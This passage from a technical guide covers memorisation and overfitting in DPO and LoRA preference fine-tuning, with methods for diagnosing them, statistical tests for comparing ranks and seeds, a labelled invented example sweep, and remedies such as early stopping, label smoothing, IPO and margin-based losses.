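|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Better in airline, retail and banking |
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.000008 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Catastrophic forgetting in airline and retail |

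The run with the largest margin and the highest accuracy did severe damage. Tang reports that, across the 16 configurations, a positive chosen reward was a better guide than either margin or accuracy. Even in the best run, 2.80 of the 2.83 points of margin came from making the rejected response less likely.

A chosen reward of −1.16 means that a typical chosen response lost probability, but how much it lost depends on whether the reward includes the factor $\beta$. DPO rewards usually include it, in which case the response kept about 1/2,300 of its original probability. Tang's formula for the chosen reward leaves $\beta$ out, and the response would then have kept 31%.

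The evidence is thin. The best run raised the average score from 0.338 to 0.355, or about six of the 375 tasks, and Tang used the same tasks that had supplied the training pairs to select it from 16 runs. Banking had scored only about 0.06 before DPO, so its collapse amounts to about five of 97 tasks. The spread in accuracy from 91% to 94% would be five pairs even if Tang had measured it on all 161. Tang reports no error bars, and all the runs used one model.

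A positive chosen reward does not prove generalisation either. A model that learns to copy its chosen responses word for word will give them a very high probability, as Pappu and colleagues' IPO models presumably did with the programs they could reproduce. A negative chosen reward can be harmless if both responses are poor, because the lost probability may go to better ones. Calculating the chosen reward on unseen pairs as well can help show whether memorisation is involved. If the reward falls equally on training and unseen pairs, fitting individual training pairs is unlikely to be the cause.

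This signal has no counterpart in an ordinary reward model, whose scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

### The size and shape of the weight update

The usual measure of the size of a weight update $\Delta W$ is its Frobenius norm $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Memorising more labels tends to require a larger update. In the linear model from the section on benign overfitting, the length of the correction needed to fit $k$ wrong labels grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$. But overconfidence and a higher learning rate usually make the update larger too, so a large norm alone is not evidence of memorisation.

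Stable rank describes the shape of the update instead:

$$\text{srank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has an ordinary rank of 3 but a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. With values of 3, 3 and 3, the stable rank would be 3. Multiplying the update by a constant doesn't change its stable rank.

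*Stable Rank as an Overfitting Signature in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, a post on a personal blog, predicts that overfitting will concentrate the update in a few directions, so that stable rank falls towards 1. It is just as reasonable to predict that stable rank will rise. Suppose the general preference contributes one singular value of 10, and 100 memorised pairs each add a singular value of 1 with its own input and output directions. The stable rank then rises from 1 to 2. Since theory does not settle whether overfitting raises or lowers stable rank, the measure is useful only if experiments show which happens.

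In a small study on the same blog, *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, Basu (2026) used DPO to train rank-128 adapters on 2,000 samples from HH-RLHF, using Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The average stable rank was about 3.6 at every model size. Across five trained models, stable rank had almost no correlation with the average margin on 495 held-out pairs. Five models are far too few to rule out a relationship, and the average held-out margin can grow without the model ranking more pairs correctly.

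The predicted collapse did not appear. *Adversarial Passes That Killed Claims* (2026), a later post on the blog, reports that the stable rank of the weight updates was indistinguishable between overfitted and other checkpoints. An earlier test had seemed to find a collapse, but it measured the model's internal activations, which the DPO model's longer text had distorted. The signal disappeared once the lengths matched. The stable-rank result is only weak evidence against the prediction. The post gives no figures for the comparison, and according to Basu's main write-up, the original runs saved no intermediate checkpoints, so nobody has yet plotted stable rank over the course of those runs.

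LoRA updates also often have a much lower stable rank than their nominal rank suggests, as Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping note in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes "intruder dimensions" in matrices fine-tuned with LoRA, which are strong new directions almost perpendicular to all those of the original matrix. Full fine-tuning does not produce them, so a difference in shape between a LoRA run and a full run may come from the training method and have nothing to do with memorisation.

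Even a genuine collapse can be part of normal learning. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, a NeurIPS paper by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, reports that a related measure of the models' internal representations of text collapsed rapidly during the first phase of ordinary pre-training.

### Routes through a mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts language model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them to process each piece of text. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) used the router's choices to track generalisation without a test set. They recorded each training text's pathway, which is the list of the most heavily used experts in every layer, with just enough experts included to cover 70% of the routing weight.

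Pathway distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's pathway into another's, averaged over pairs of texts. The idea is that a model that memorises texts one by one needs a separate pathway for each, while a model that has learned common rules can use the same pathway for many. Pathway consistency measures how smoothly a single text's pathway continues from one layer to the next. The published formula gives lower values for smoother pathways, but the paper reports positive correlations with accuracy, so anyone who uses the measure should check the sign.

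In the pre-training of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, pathway distance rose while the model was memorising individual texts and fell afterwards, even though the training loss on those texts had stopped improving. Across four subject areas, the correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. Validation loss tracked accuracy much less reliably, with correlations from −0.58 to 0.55.

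These correlations look stronger than they are. Li and colleagues sampled only ten checkpoints and left out those from before accuracy began its sustained rise. Their rank correlations for maths are exactly what four checkpoints with one tie would give. When accuracy climbs steadily, anything else with a steady trend, including the number of training steps, will correlate with it almost perfectly.

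The distance can also be misleading. Very early in pre-training, it was low because most texts took nearly the same route, although the model had not yet learned much. In the last layer, it increased after memorisation. A reward model that relied on length might well send many pairs along similar routes too, because it would apply the same shortcut to each of them.

Using these measures for preference training would take new experiments. Pre-training passes over its data roughly once and starts with an untrained router, while preference fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset and starts from a model whose router is already trained. Most of the models in the earlier sections are also dense, so they have no experts to route between, and Li and colleagues leave an equivalent for dense models to future work.

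### From a warning to a verdict

A clear gap between seen and unseen pairs at the same checkpoint is enough to conclude that the model has memorised something about its training pairs. A drop at an epoch boundary is also strong evidence of memorisation, once a developer has allowed for the optimiser's effects. Neither sign shows that the memorisation did harm, so the next step is to compare held-out accuracy before and after the extra epochs.

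A negative chosen reward needs a different test, because any damage is likely to be in the model's own writing. The developer should generate responses from that checkpoint and an earlier one and have a judge compare them. No study described here gives a threshold for the norm, stable rank or pathway measures that separates good preference runs from bad ones. If a run's value differs from those of otherwise identical runs, that might be a reason to inspect the run, but not to reject a checkpoint.

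Only a fall in performance on new pairs or in newly generated text can justify the verdict that training has made the model worse.

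## How to run and read a capacity comparison

If a rank-64 run has lower accuracy on new pairs than a rank-16 run, the extra capacity is only one possible cause. A well-designed comparison rules out the other causes one at a time.

| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Same starting model, training pairs, data order and batch size | Different data |
| A separately tuned learning rate for each arm | Steps too large or too small for that rank |
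| Several seeds per arm | Luck in the initial weights and data order |
| Each arm at its best validation checkpoint | One arm trained for too long or too short a time |
| All arms at equal training loss | One arm fits its data faster |
| A test set that played no part in any choice | Luck in choosing settings and checkpoints |

### Arms and held-out sets

Suppose a developer has 20,000 training pairs. A reasonable sweep would compare full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 4, 16, 64 and 256. If the developer reverses 1,000 labels to test for memorisation, every arm should have the same 1,000 reversed. LoRA should also adapt the same weight matrices at every rank.

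Using the same batch size can still favour full fine-tuning over LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and that raising the rank does not fix this. The gap was smaller at a batch size of 32 in their test, so small batches make the comparison fairer.

The held-out pairs need at least three groups: a validation set for choosing learning rates and checkpoints, a test set that stays unused until those choices are final, and a shifted set that differs from the training pairs in some known way. All pairs that share a prompt belong in the same group.

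The separate test set is needed because the highest of many validation scores is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their validation scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1.4 points, which is typical for about 1,000 pairs. The highest score will then exceed the true accuracy by more than 2.5 points on average. Checkpoints from one run share much of their error, so the real excess is smaller, but it still favours whichever arm had more checkpoints or learning rates to choose from.

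Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO at ranks 16 and 64 to train four models on tasks that involve software tools, with half of the 144 tasks reserved for testing. Two language models rated the behaviour. Each trained model's test scores came from the rater that had not supplied its training labels, so a model could not raise its scores by learning the quirks of the rater that had. The two ranks gave roughly the same results. However, Plaut measured the safety and helpfulness of the agents' actions rather than the ranking of new pairs, and did not have enough memory to include full fine-tuning.

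### A learning rate for each arm

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, looked at 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. This is risky because scores can depend heavily on the rate. In their own experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with rank-128 adapters scored 6.9% on maths problems at a learning rate of 0.000011, 20.5% at 0.00063 and zero at 0.0063. The best rate also rose with the batch size, so a developer who changes one has to retune the other.

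A shared learning rate can even create a pattern across ranks that has nothing to do with capacity. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on number sequences written by another model that had been instructed to love cats, then counted how often the trained model named the cat as its favourite animal. With one learning rate for all ranks, the preference for cats was strongest at middle ranks, as an earlier study had reported. When they tuned the rate at each rank, the preference was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank increased. This outcome differs from held-out accuracy on preference pairs, but a shared learning rate could distort a preference sweep in the same way.

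How far the best rate moves depends on the scaling factor $s = \alpha/r$. Earlier, a calculation of the first training step gave an update proportional to $\eta s r$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, also analysed later steps, when both LoRA matrices have moved. In wide layers the largest term is then proportional to $\eta^2 s r$. If $s$ is the same at every rank, keeping this term constant requires

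$$\eta \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}$$

so a rank four times as high needs half the learning rate. If $\alpha$ is the same at every rank, $s$ shrinks as $r$ grows and the best rate hardly changes. The analysis simplifies the Adam optimiser and trains only one layer, but it predicts real sweeps quite well. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) lists the best rates for LoRA with Adam when $s$ is 2 at every rank. The column for the rule starts from the observed value at rank 2.

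| Rank | $1/\sqrt{r}$ rule | Best rate, maths data | Best rate, code data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 32 | 0.00025 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 128 | 0.00013 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 512 | 0.00006 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 |

The rule is accurate enough to centre each arm's grid but not to replace the search, because at rank 128 the best learning rates for the two datasets differ by a factor of three. The grid for full fine-tuning should start about ten times lower than LoRA's. If the best rate tested is at the edge of a grid, the developer should extend the grid, because a better rate may lie outside it.

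A developer should choose each arm's learning rate by validation accuracy rather than raw validation loss, and can use loss after temperature scaling to break near-ties. With five arms and five rates per arm, tuning takes 25 runs on one seed, and two more seeds at the chosen rates take another ten. If 35 runs are too many, it is better to drop arms than to skip tuning. Comparing only ranks 16 and 64 takes 14 runs.

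The result of the comparison may also depend on the amount of data. With 10,000 examples, Feng, Springer and colleagues saw a clear effect at low ranks and very little at rank 32 and above. With 500,000, the effect was strong at every rank they tested. The results of a rank sweep on 20,000 pairs therefore may not hold for 200,000.

### Two matched comparisons

Each run should save checkpoints at regular intervals, perhaps ten per epoch. A constant learning rate, which Thinking Machines Lab used, makes these checkpoints easier to interpret. If the rate instead decays to zero over the run, a checkpoint from halfway through will differ from the final model of a run half as long, whose rate would already have reached zero.

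Comparing every arm at its best validation checkpoint shows which rank gives the better model when training stops at the right time. Rank 64 might match rank 16 at their best checkpoints and fall behind only later, in which case the extra capacity does no harm if training stops early enough.

A higher-rank arm may end training with lower test accuracy because it fits the data faster, or because it fits the data in a way that generalises worse. Comparing arms at equal training loss helps separate these explanations. If two arms have equal test accuracy at the same training loss, speed is the likelier explanation for any gap at the end of training. If the rank 64 arm is already less accurate at that loss, it has learned something less useful from the same pairs.

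The loss for this comparison should come from scoring one fixed sample of training pairs at every checkpoint, not from the training log. The loss also depends on the size of the margins, so the comparison is worth repeating at equal training accuracy.

If some arms never reach as low a loss as the others, the comparison has to use the lowest loss that all of them reached. It can't show what would happen at lower losses.

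### Is a five-point gap real?

Suppose two finished models rank the same 2,000 test pairs. Rank 16 gets 72% right and rank 64 gets 67%.

| | Rank 64 right | Rank 64 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 right | 1,180 | 260 |
| Rank 16 wrong | 160 | 400 |

The 1,580 pairs on which both models are right or both are wrong carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 420. If the models were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{420}$, or about 20. The actual difference is 100, so

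$$z = \frac{260 - 160}{\sqrt{260 + 160}} \approx 4.9$$

A gap this large would arise by chance about once in a million tries. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of pairs would give a $z$ of only 3.4, because it ignores that both models get many of the same pairs right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis for this reason. Miller's formula for the standard error of the average difference gives 1.0 point here, so the 95% interval is 3 to 7 points.

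With 200 test pairs in the same proportions, the counts would be 26 and 16, $z$ would be about 1.5, and the interval would run from −1.3 to 11.3 points. A test set of that size would miss a real five-point gap about two times in three.

Miller also gives a formula for how many pairs a comparison needs. If the models disagree on 21% of pairs, as they do here, the numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level are:

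| True difference | Test pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 650 |
| 3 points | 1,800 |
| 2 points | 4,100 |
| 1 point | 16,500 |

If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, differences in measured accuracy are only half as large as differences in true accuracy, so a test set that looks big enough may still be too small to detect a change that matters.

Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons. If the arms were all equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 40%. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) corrects for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) starts with a single repeated-measures analysis of variance across all the models. Naming one main comparison in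 advance, such as rank 16 against rank 64, is simpler and keeps more statistical power.

### Pairs that share a prompt

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt usually aren't. If rank 64 has misunderstood what one prompt asks for, it may get several of that prompt's pairs wrong. Suppose every prompt has $k$ pairs and the model differences on two pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard error then grows by a factor of

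$$\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4 and the $z$ of 4.9 falls to about 3.5. With a correlation of 1, the 2,000 pairs would count as only about 333 independent pairs, and $z$ would be 2.0. Adjustments this large do occur. Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the simple one on a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.1 times on another.

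Resampling gives a confidence interval for the accuracy difference between the two models without a formula. The developer draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, takes all the pairs from each prompt drawn and calculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Drawing individual pairs instead would separate pairs that share a prompt and make the interval too narrow. If the split held out whole annotators, the developer should draw annotators instead of prompts.

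The developer also has to decide whether prompts with more pairs should count for more. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reports that one Bradley-Terry reward model scored 74.3% with all pairs weighted equally and 73.4% with all prompts weighted equally. That 0.9-point difference is as large as some effects people look for in rank sweeps.

### How much do seeds matter?

A significant McNemar result shows that one trained model orders pairs more accurately than another. It doesn't show whether two new runs at the same ranks would differ in the same direction.

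In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used rank-32 adapters to teach models to reason in Greek. After spending weeks interpreting differences between training datasets, they trained one set-up three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had been trying to explain. Two runs agreed closely and one did much worse, so the variation may be better described as an occasional bad run than as ordinary scatter.

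The seed mattered far less for the reward model in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, which scored 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6% with three seeds. Its average margin size varied from 1.45 to 1.57, or about 8%, so even a moderate difference in margin between two ranks can be due to chance. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the data order and the initial LoRA weights and concluded that DPO generally made models less sensitive to the seed. These results suggest that preference training may vary less with the seed than the Greek reasoning runs did, but three seeds are too few to be sure, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value.

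If each arm has $n$ seeds and accuracy varies between seeds with standard deviation $\tau$, the total standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2 + \frac{2\tau^2}{n}}$$

In the example, the standard error from the test pairs is about 1.4 points after adjusting for shared prompts. With three seeds per arm and the reward model's seed-to-seed variation of 0.3 points, the total standard error hardly changes, and a five-point gap is still more than three standard errors. If the variation is 4.4 points, as in the Greek runs, the total rises to 3.9 points and the same gap is only 1.3 standard errors. More test pairs would barely help, because most of the error then comes from variation between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to detect a difference of 6.3 points reliably, and about 40 for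 3.2 points.

Using the same seeds in every arm allows a seed-by-seed comparison. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a preference method called GAPO beat SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points on three seeds. The paper reports the development seed separately, which is good practice because the settings were chosen using that seed.

The last check is to run the whole analysis on two models that should not differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind on two samples from the same model. For a rank sweep, the equivalent is to compare two rank-16 runs with different seeds. If those runs differ with a $z$ of 3, a $z$ of 3.5 between rank 16 and rank 64 is very little evidence of an effect of rank.

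### From patterns to diagnoses

When a difference is larger than the noise, the pattern across several measurements suggests its cause. Each row below compares a model with an earlier checkpoint or a lower-rank arm. "Test accuracy" is accuracy on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts.

| Diagnosis | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Healthy fitting | Training fit improves, and test accuracy rises or holds |
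| Overconfidence | Test loss rises, test accuracy holds, and temperature scaling repairs the loss |
| Benign memorisation | The model fits reversed labels, and test accuracy holds |
| Harmful memorisation | The model fits reversed labels, and test accuracy falls |
| Shortcut learning | Accuracy falls only on shifted sets |
| Drift in generation | Only the win rate falls |
| Underfitting | Training fit and test accuracy are both low, and more training or a higher learning rate raises both |

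Held-out accuracy should be said to hold only if the confidence interval for its change excludes any fall big enough to matter. An interval from −4 to +4 points is consistent with no change, but also with a serious loss.

Some rows need a follow-up test before the diagnosis is firm. Accuracy on shifted sets can also fall because of poor coverage or different raters, so the developer should split the results by length or another suspected feature. The shortcut may also come from the starting model, in which case every arm would inherit it and comparing ranks would not reveal it. Blair and colleagues found that three standard text encoders, before any preference training, scored 58 to 60% on real preferences but only 6 to 27% on cases where a statement with similar wording took the opposite side.

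A result that suggests harmful memorisation also needs a follow-up, because a model can memorise labels while getting worse for another reason. Comparing repeated pairs with fresh ones, as described earlier, can show whether repetition is the cause. Feng, Springer and colleagues used this design in one experiment and found that, after 4,500 steps of plain gradient descent, a rank-8 model had learned the preference for cats from 100,000 different examples but not from 10,000 examples repeated 30 times.

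### An invented sweep

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model with DPO for up to three epochs on the 20,000 pairs, 1,000 of which have reversed labels. The test set and the shifted set have 2,000 pairs each, and the win rate is measured on 500 prompts. The table shows the results from one of three seeds. The other two seeds gave test accuracies within one percentage point of those shown.

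| Arm and checkpoint | Training accuracy, unchanged pairs | Agreement with reversed labels | Test accuracy | Test loss | Test loss after scaling | Shifted accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 4, epoch 3 | 66% | 34% | 66% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 61% | 53% |
| Rank 16, epoch 1 | 73% | 32% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 66% | 61% |
| Rank 16, epoch 3 | 80% | 50% | 72% | 0.74 | 0.56 | 66% | 60% |
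| Rank 64, epoch 1 | 74% | 34% | 72% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 61% | 60% |
| Rank 64, epoch 3 | 93% | 87% | 67% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 57% | 53% |
| Full fine-tuning, epoch 1 | 73% | 32% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 66% | 49% |

The rank 4 model seems to be underfitting. It agrees with 34% of the reversed labels, slightly more than the rank 16 model did after one epoch, but its test accuracy is 66%, so it would be expected to score 34% even if it had memorised nothing. Rank 4 did best at the highest learning rate in its grid, so the developer extends the grid, and test accuracy rises to 72%. The learning rate had caused the low accuracy, and without this check the developer would have blamed the rank.

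Rank 16 shows healthy fitting after one epoch. By the third epoch, it matches half the reversed labels, well above the 28% expected without memorisation. Its test loss has risen from 0.56 to 0.74, but scaling brings it back to 0.56. The model has memorised some labels and become overconfident, but its accuracy on new pairs is unchanged.

After one epoch, rank 64 is as accurate as rank 16 on the test set but 5 points behind on the shifted set. It has memorised very little, so a shortcut is the first thing to look for. By the third epoch, it shows the pattern of harmful memorisation. It fits 87% of the reversed labels, and its test accuracy has dropped to 67%. Scaling lowers its loss only to 0.62, so overconfidence can't explain all of the damage.

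Full fine-tuning matches rank 16 on every ranking measure after one epoch, but its win rate is 12 points lower. The lower win rate reflects drift in generation, which a developer who tested only on held-out pairs would miss.

The two ranks have the same test accuracy at their best validation checkpoints, both after one epoch, so the third-epoch results don't show that rank 64 generalises worse than rank 16. The developer also finds a checkpoint midway through rank 64's second epoch with the same training loss and training accuracy as rank 16's final one. Its test accuracy is 71%, against 72% for rank 16, a difference too small to detect with 2,000 pairs. The same process seems to have occurred at both ranks and gone further at rank 64. The extra capacity let the model memorise more labels in three epochs, and most of the fall in test accuracy came after the checkpoint that matches rank 16's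 final one. For this developer, the length of training matters more to test accuracy than the choice between the two ranks. The shortcut is a separate problem, since it had appeared by the end of the first epoch.

### Overlapping diagnoses and a budget for one measurement

Several diagnoses can apply to the same checkpoint. Overconfidence often accompanies memorisation, whether harmful or benign, because both grow as training continues. Healthy fitting can occur with benign memorisation, a shortcut or a falling win rate, because that diagnosis covers only the training pairs and the test set. The final rank-64 checkpoint probably has harmful memorisation, overconfidence and a shortcut. Its lower win rate may be a separate problem or a result of these three.

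A model cannot show both harmful memorisation and healthy fitting on the same test set when measured against the same reference point. Its memorisation also cannot be both benign and harmful for the test set as a whole, but the model can keep its overall accuracy while getting worse on a rare type of prompt. Underfitting rarely occurs with widespread memorisation, because a model that fits most of the reversed labels is fitting its training data very closely.

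A developer who can make only one measurement should measure the paired difference in accuracy between the checkpoint in question and an earlier checkpoint or a lower-rank arm, using a large set of new prompts. This is the only measurement in the table that directly shows whether a model has become worse at ranking the kind of pair it was trained to rank. Agreement with reversed labels gives more information about the mechanism, but alone it can't distinguish harmless memorisation at rank 16 from harmful memorisation at rank 64. The developer should save the margin of every pair so that they can also calculate the raw loss, the loss after scaling and the accuracy for long and short responses without scoring the pairs again.

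## Ways to reduce harmful memorisation

In the invented sweep, temperature scaling lowered the rank-64 model's test loss but could not recover the five points of test accuracy it had lost by its third epoch. A remedy for harmful memorisation has to reverse or prevent that drop in accuracy by making the model rank more new pairs correctly. Much of the published evidence concerns other outcomes, such as smaller margins, lower test loss or a higher win rate.

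### Stopping after one epoch

Held-out accuracy results directly support early stopping. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models ranked unseen pairs more accurately after one epoch than after three, and stopping earlier also helped Le and colleagues' model.

Many developers routinely train reward models for one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) does so because Bradley-Terry models are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch", and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does so because preference datasets are small relative to the model's capacity. Neither explanation is a test of whether one epoch works best. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that several projects got strong results with two or more epochs, and it varies the number from one to three. Developers who save checkpoints can choose one by validation accuracy instead of following a fixed rule.

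Validation accuracy may not be enough to choose when to stop DPO training. In *ECHO*, held-out ranking accuracy levelled off early in every run while the margins kept growing. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, the better a run ranked held-out responses, the less often a public reward model preferred its writing to the base model's. *Olmo 3* describes training for one epoch, varying the learning rate and the number of pairs, and choosing between checkpoints using a range of tasks and the developers' own reading of the outputs.

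*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) offers an explanation of why stopping early works. Suppose response A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have true rewards of 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C has a 27% probability of winning that one comparison. If it does, the training loss is lowest when C's score is infinitely far above A's.

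They show that after one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If A beats B 731 times, the scores are proportional to 461 for A, 1 for C and −462 for B, so a single comparison can't push C to the top. But B ranks far below C, although the two are equally good, because B was compared with A more often. One step protects against rare errors but doesn't recover the true rewards, so stopping too early also has a drawback.

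### Lower rank and a stronger reference penalty

The evidence for lowering the LoRA rank is weaker. Le and colleagues halved the rank and saw only small gains on other datasets. In Blair and colleagues' adapter sweep, the step size changed along with the rank, so the effect of rank alone is unclear.

Raising $\beta$ in DPO is supposed to keep the model closer to the reference model. Let $u$ be the DPO margin before multiplication by $\beta$, so a pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-\beta u)$. The table compares a pair the model has learned well with a mislabelled pair that the model still ranks in the opposite order to its label.

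| | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Well-learned pair, $u = 20$ | 0.119 | 0.00005 |
| Mislabelled pair, $u = -10$ | 0.731 | 0.993 |

With a larger $\beta$, the well-learned pair stops affecting training sooner, which limits how far the model drifts. But the mislabelled pair then has about 22,000 times the weight of the well-learned one, compared with 6 times at the smaller $\beta$. So raising $\beta$ could preserve the quality of the model's writing without preventing it from memorising wrong labels. This calculation covers only two pairs at fixed values of $u$. A proper test would measure agreement with reversed labels at several values of $\beta$, with the learning rate tuned for each.

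Deng and colleagues varied $\beta$ for AMaPO and found that ranking accuracy and win rate both rose and then fell as $\beta$ increased, with the best results near $\beta = 3$. AMaPO has no reference model, and its $\beta$ only scales the length-adjusted log-probabilities and the extra margin, so this result is not evidence about the reference penalty.

### Label smoothing and IPO

Label smoothing gives the margin a finite target by treating every label as wrong with probability $e$. The loss is then the same as for raters who split $1-e$ to $e$, with a slope of $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$, and it is lowest at

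$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With $e = 0.1$ the target is 2.2, and with $e = 0.2$ it is 1.4. If a margin exceeds the target, the loss pushes it back down.

Label smoothing limits overconfidence but does little to stop a model from fitting wrong labels. At a margin of −1, a mislabelled pair has a gradient weight of 0.63 when $e$ is 0.1, compared with 0.73 under the ordinary loss. A model with enough capacity can still give every training pair, including the mislabelled ones, the target margin of 2.2. Smoothing might help when capacity is limited, because the smoothed loss pushes well-fitted pairs back if their margins move away from the target, whereas the ordinary loss barely opposes a change to a margin that is already large.

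IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\left(u - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss pulls every $u$ towards 5, in proportion to its distance from that target, so it pulls a mislabelled pair at $u = -10$ three times as hard as a pair at $u = 0$. A finite target therefore doesn't rule out memorisation, and Pappu and colleagues found that IPO models could reproduce nearly a fifth of one set of training programs.

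Label smoothing and IPO both did worse than standard DPO in the published comparisons. For *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores chat responses from 1 to 10. DPO scored 7.40, DPO with label smoothing scored 7.12 at both $e = 0.1$ and $e = 0.2$, and IPO scored 6.50, below the 6.84 of the model before preference training. In Deng and colleagues' four set-ups, IPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.3 to 6.5 points lower than DPO's. These tests evaluated the responses the models wrote, so smoothing or IPO could still have improved the ranking of held-out pairs.

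### Targets set by the strength of a preference

Label smoothing gives an obvious preference and a near-tie the same target. Kim and colleagues' method, MMPO, uses ratings to distinguish them. If the chosen response's rating is higher by $q$, the target probability is $\sigma(\gamma q)$, where $\gamma$ is a constant tuned on validation accuracy. The loss is then lowest when the margin is $\gamma q$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a rating gap of 1 gives a target margin of 0.5, and a gap of 6 gives 3.

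They trained models on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated each response, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Model | Standard loss | MMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 59.4% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 7B, DPO | 73.0% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 2B, reward model | 63.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 7B, reward model | 73.3% | 74.6% |

This is the right kind of evidence because it measures how well the models rank pairs from other datasets. But the gains are uneven. The 7B reward model gained 5 points on the hardest chat pairs and lost 6 on reasoning. The 7B DPO model's predicted probabilities also became much better calibrated, although temperature scaling might have achieved this with less compute.

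MMPO's finite target is probably not the main reason for its improvement, because label smoothing also has one and did worse than plain DPO on MT-Bench. MMPO did slightly better than plain DPO, at 7.53. It also uses information about how much better each chosen response is. A developer with only binary labels can't use MMPO in this form, although Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the gap from how similar the two responses are.

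They also describe a sharp rise in the DPO model's margins on validation pairs in the third epoch as overfitting. The model's MT-Bench score fell at the same time, which is a reason for concern, but larger margins alone don't show that the model ranks responses worse. With MMPO, the margins stayed moderate and the MT-Bench score rose between the second and third epochs.

### Adaptive margins

AMaPO also puts a margin in the loss, but with a different effect. Let $r$ be a pair's length-adjusted score difference, and let $\mu$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of $r$ in the current batch. For a pair below the batch average, Deng and colleagues compute

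$$g = \frac{\mu - r}{s}\,\mu$$

and, when $g$ is positive, minimise $-\log\sigma(r - \beta e^{g})$. A pair above the average gets no extra margin. With $\mu = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, a pair at $r = -1$ has $g = 0.75$ and an extra margin of about 6.4. Its gradient weight rises from 0.73 to more than 0.99.

The extra margin shifts the logistic curve, which still has no minimum, so $r$ has no finite target. It also gives misranked pairs more influence on training, including any with wrong labels. AMaPO still did well on unseen UltraFeedback pairs, although both properties might be expected to increase memorisation. The fairest comparison is with SimPO, the method AMaPO extends. The figures are ranking accuracy.

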